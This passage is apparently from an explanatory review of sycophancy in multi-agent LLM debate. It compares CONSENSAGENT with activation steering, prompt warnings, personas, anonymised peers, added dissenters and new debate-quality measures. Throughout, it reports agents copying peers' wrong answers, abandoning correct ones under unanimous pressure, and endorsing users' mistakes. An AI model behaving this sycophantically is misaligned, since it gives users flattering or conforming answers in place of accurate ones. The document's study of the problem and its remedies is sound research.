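The three researchers who developed CONSENSAGENT later co-wrote *A Diagnostic Study* with three others, but they didn't run CONSENSAGENT again there. They used GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to test new ways of measuring how agents influence one another. They also criticise their earlier approach, listing prompt optimisation among the methods that push agents towards agreement without fixing the faulty interaction behind the error. They argue that optimising for consensus makes the problem worse if the agreement comes from copying.

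## How does it compare with other ways of reducing sycophancy?

CONSENSAGENT tries to reduce copying by rewriting the question. Other researchers have changed the models, the agents' instructions, what agents know about their peers, or the mix of answers in the debate. Some have removed the exchange between agents altogether. There is no common test for ranking these approaches. The studies use different models and questions and define sycophancy differently, so a ten-point gain in one may mean less than a five-point gain in another.

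### Changing the model

*Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent methods that modify a single model. Li and colleagues look for the attention heads linked to sycophancy, which are parts of the model that draw on earlier text to help predict the next word, and change how much influence those heads have. Beigi and colleagues train the model's step-by-step reasoning with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

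Methods like these usually require access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders can't adjust its attention heads. CONSENSAGENT only needs to exchange text with its agents, so it can use almost any model as an agent. The optimiser it needs is fine-tuned, but is a separate model from the agents.

Kumarappan and Mujoo edited a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, instead of changing its weights. This also requires access to the inside of the model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B exam questions that it could answer confidently, along with pre-written arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. They then calculated the average change that the arguments caused in the activations and subtracted a multiple of it. The probability of the peers' wrong answer fell by 32.5 percentage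 points, but the probability of the right answer rose by only 10.5. Most of the remaining probability went to the other two wrong options.

Ordinary training may do more to reduce sycophancy. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests, base models gave way to their peers at least as often as the finished versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. When one test presented the peers' answers as the model's own earlier replies, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave way 92% of the time and the finished version 38%.

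### Instructions and roles

Changing the agents' instructions takes far fewer resources. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, adapted a finding from political science that paying survey respondents for correct answers reduces partisan bias. They told agents that each correct answer would earn a fixed payoff and that their goal was to maximise the total. The agents, which were GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, debated in groups of three. The new prompt did not significantly reduce switches from correct to incorrect answers, and in many cases it increased them.

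This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that models give too much weight to claims in their prompts. An agent that overrates its peers' answers will adopt them even if its only goal is to be correct.

A more specific warning can work better. Kumarappan and Mujoo instructed Llama-3.1-8B to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said and to check them with its own reasoning. The rate at which it gave way to three unanimous peers fell from 76% to 11%. (They estimated these rates from the model's activations, not from written answers.) Four other warnings lowered the rate by between 19 and 57 points. But the best warning did much less when the prompt stated that the wrong answer was correct and didn't mention other models. In that case, the rate fell only from 64% to 50%.

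Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts that gave agents different personalities, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy. They tried these personalities in different combinations.

They also had GPT-5-mini rate how far agents echoed each other in debates without these prompts. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, agents with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902. Some of that correlation is built in, because an agent that never changes its answer can't abandon a correct one and will also tend to get a low rating for echoing.

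The worst teams were usually made up of peacemakers. The best were less agreeable overall but often mixed peacemakers with troublemakers, and Yao and colleagues conclude that moderate sycophancy can help a debate. But the evidence for mixing is weak. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 83.6% on CommonsenseQA with no personality prompts and 83.9% with the best of 45 combinations, which could easily beat the baseline by chance with that many attempts. When Qwen debated Llama 3.3 70B, the best pair was two troublemakers, which scored 82.1%. A single Qwen3-32B scored 85.5%, higher than any of these pairs.

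### Is some yielding useful?

When two agents disagree and one of them is right, they can agree on the right answer only if the other yields. This reason for yielding doesn't depend on the small differences above. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, yielding did slightly more good than harm.

Yao and colleagues' objection that CONSENSAGENT overlooks useful yielding applies well only to the copy trigger. The swap trigger rarely interrupts useful yielding, because agents that swap answers remain as divided as before. The stall trigger targets the opposite problem, stubbornness.

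A trigger gives the agents a new version of the question but doesn't reverse changes to their answers, so an agent that has just adopted a correct answer can keep it. The consistency score is more clearly biased against yielding. If the debate ends without consensus, an answer that an agent adopted in the second round because of a good argument gets less credit than one that an agent never reconsidered.

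### Information about peers

Another approach is to hide who gave each answer. In a standard debate, the prompt tells each agent which earlier answer was its own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these labels in *When Identity Skews Debate*, so that an agent has to choose between two answers based on their content. This requires only a small change to the prompt and no training.

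To measure the effect, they looked at cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed. Conformity is how often the agent then adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. In their model of debate, the gap between the two has two sources:

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / B

Here b_peer and b_self are the agent's prior belief in each answer, w_peer and w_self are the weights it gives to each source, and B is its total belief across all answers after the update. If the agents are copies of one model, neither gives better answers on average, so the difference in belief cancels out over many questions and any remaining gap comes from the labels.

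Removing the labels showed a bias towards the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was for Qwen2.5-32B on medical exam questions. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time, compared with 51% and 49% without labels. Removing the labels reduced switches from a right answer to a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but reduced switches from a wrong answer to a peer's right one by only 14.9%.

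These figures suggest that the labels do more harm than good. But an agent that picks its own answer half the time isn't necessarily reasoning well, since a coin toss would give the same result. Anonymity also doesn't remove the pressure to agree with a majority. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, hiding the peers' names didn't help as long as the prompt still stated that all three agreed. The model gave way 81% of the time with that statement and 36% without it.

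Kasprova and colleagues gave agents more information about their peers. Six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, discussed whether a user's answer to an exam question was correct. The researchers first measured how often each model endorsed users' mistakes, then showed every agent a ranking of its peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic" during the discussion. The accuracy of the majority's final answer rose by 10.5 percentage points, and by about 14 points when they repeated the experiment on 15 new subjects.

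This experiment measures agreement with a mistaken user, whereas CONSENSAGENT's questions contain no user opinion. The user was always wrong, so an agent that rejected every user answer would have scored 100%. The rankings may have helped partly by making agents more suspicious of users. Random rankings generally reduced sycophancy less than real ones, which suggests that the information in the rankings mattered too. A test that included users with correct answers would show whether the agents had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more likely to disagree.

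### Adding a dissenter

Kumarappan and Mujoo found that one peer arguing for the right answer protected the model against the others. The table gives the percentage of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B gave way to the wrong answer. The rows show three ways of presenting the peers' answers in the prompt.

| Presentation | Three wrong peers | Two wrong, one arguing for the right answer | Two wrong, one only stating the right answer |
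|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the user's message | 76 | 5 | 13 |
| The model's own earlier replies | 98 | 25 | 35 |
| Output from a tool | 98 | 44 | 55 |

The dissenter lowered the rate by 54 to 73 points, and most of the benefit remained when it gave no reasons. Breaking the peers' unanimity seems to be what matters. When the user's message included answers from four peers, the model gave way 80% of the time if all four were wrong, but less than 13% of the time if three were wrong.

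Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that developers should build dissent into their systems instead of relying on defensive prompts. The comparison is a little uneven, because they varied how the peers' answers were presented when testing the dissenter, but varied the wording of the pressure when testing the best warning. A dissenter is also harder to arrange in a real debate. The researchers could assign a peer to defend the right answer because they knew what it was, but in a real debate nobody does. An agent told to disagree with a correct majority would argue for a wrong answer. The model mostly resisted lone wrong peers in these tests, but the researchers had chosen questions that it already answered confidently.

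The result still casts doubt on remedies that only change the prompt. If agents give way because their peers are unanimous, a clearer question doesn't remove that pressure. CONSENSAGENT can reopen a debate after a suspicious consensus, but it doesn't assign any agent to question the agreed answer. But a clearer question could create a dissenter by leading an agent to the right answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment can't show whether clearer questions would help, because it used one model reading pre-written answers and never rewrote the question.

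### Leaving out the exchange

Agents that never see each other's answers can't copy them. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with isolated self-correction, in which each agent reconsiders only its own previous answer. Teams of ten identical agents, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered difficult mathematics and science questions over three rounds. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction and was no more accurate, and sometimes less.

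The extra cost comes mainly from agents reading each other's explanations. In a full debate, each of the ten agents reads explanations of up to about 140 tokens from nine peers, which adds as many as 12,600 tokens in every round after the first. CONSENSAGENT attributes high costs to sycophancy that prolongs debates, but this reading cost arises even when the number of rounds is fixed.

Agents in these debates adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. In the worst case, some agent gave the correct answer but the final vote rejected it on 32.3% of questions. Lucky guesses are likely in a group of ten, so some of those correct answers were probably guesses that no vote would have picked.

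Wynn and colleagues also found that debate often did worse than a simple vote on the agents' first answers. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered accuracy in all ten teams they tested, including those that mixed different models. The largest loss was on a general-knowledge exam, where the accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%.

These results don't show that CONSENSAGENT would perform worse than self-correction, because Bertalanič and Fortuna deliberately tested small, identical models with no roles or guidance, and neither team rewrote the questions.

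### Measuring the discussion itself

Because imitation or a dominant agent can produce consensus, Pitre and colleagues propose four other measures of a debate in *A Diagnostic Study*:

- **Engagement** is how much agents change their positions, weighted by the quality of their reasons.
- **Responsiveness** is how often agents move closer to the rest of the group, also weighted by the quality of their reasons.
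- **Influence asymmetry** is how unevenly influence is spread. It is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it.
- **Balance** is high when agreement develops gradually, and low when it comes all at once or the group swings back and forth.

Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the formula for balance is:

balance = (1 − C_max / C_total) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

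C_total is the fall in disagreement over the whole debate, C_max is the largest fall in one round, V is the number of times disagreement changes direction, and T is the number of rounds. If disagreement falls in three equal steps, balance is 2/3. If it all disappears in one step, balance is 0, even if that happened because one agent pointed out an obvious arithmetic mistake.

A language model rates the quality of the reasons, so the first three measures depend on its judgement. To check the measures, Pitre and colleagues prompted agents to agree without evidence, and engagement fell by 64% and responsiveness by 31%. Such agreement is easier to detect than the copying CONSENSAGENT looks for, where the agent also repeats its peer's explanation and may appear to have good reasons.

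They then compared the measures with human preferences in debates on city planning and politics, and with correct answers on exam questions. They reversed the scale for influence asymmetry so that higher scores were better.

| Signal | Picks the debate that people preferred | Correlation with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 51–57% | 0.17–0.20 |
| Rating by a language model | 56–63% | 0.35–0.39 |
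| Average of the four measures | 70–75% | 0.52–0.57 |

Consensus was barely more informative than guessing, which would pick the preferred debate 50% of the time. The four measures did much better, but some agreement with people's judgments is unsurprising. The researchers had asked people to judge engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are close to the qualities the measures describe.

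When most agents started with a wrong answer, debates with high scores recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. The gap overstates what the measures can predict, because a group can't recover unless some agents change their answers, and changing answers raises the engagement score. On several measures, accuracy levelled off or fell at the highest scores, so maximising them could make a system less accurate.

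The measures do show what a system can miss by optimising for consensus. In the Brubeck debate, all the disagreement disappeared in one step after the rewrite, so balance is 0. Both agents that switched adopted the same peer's answer, so influence asymmetry is 1, although the rewrite, rather than the peer, may have caused them to switch. These are the worst possible scores on two of the four measures.
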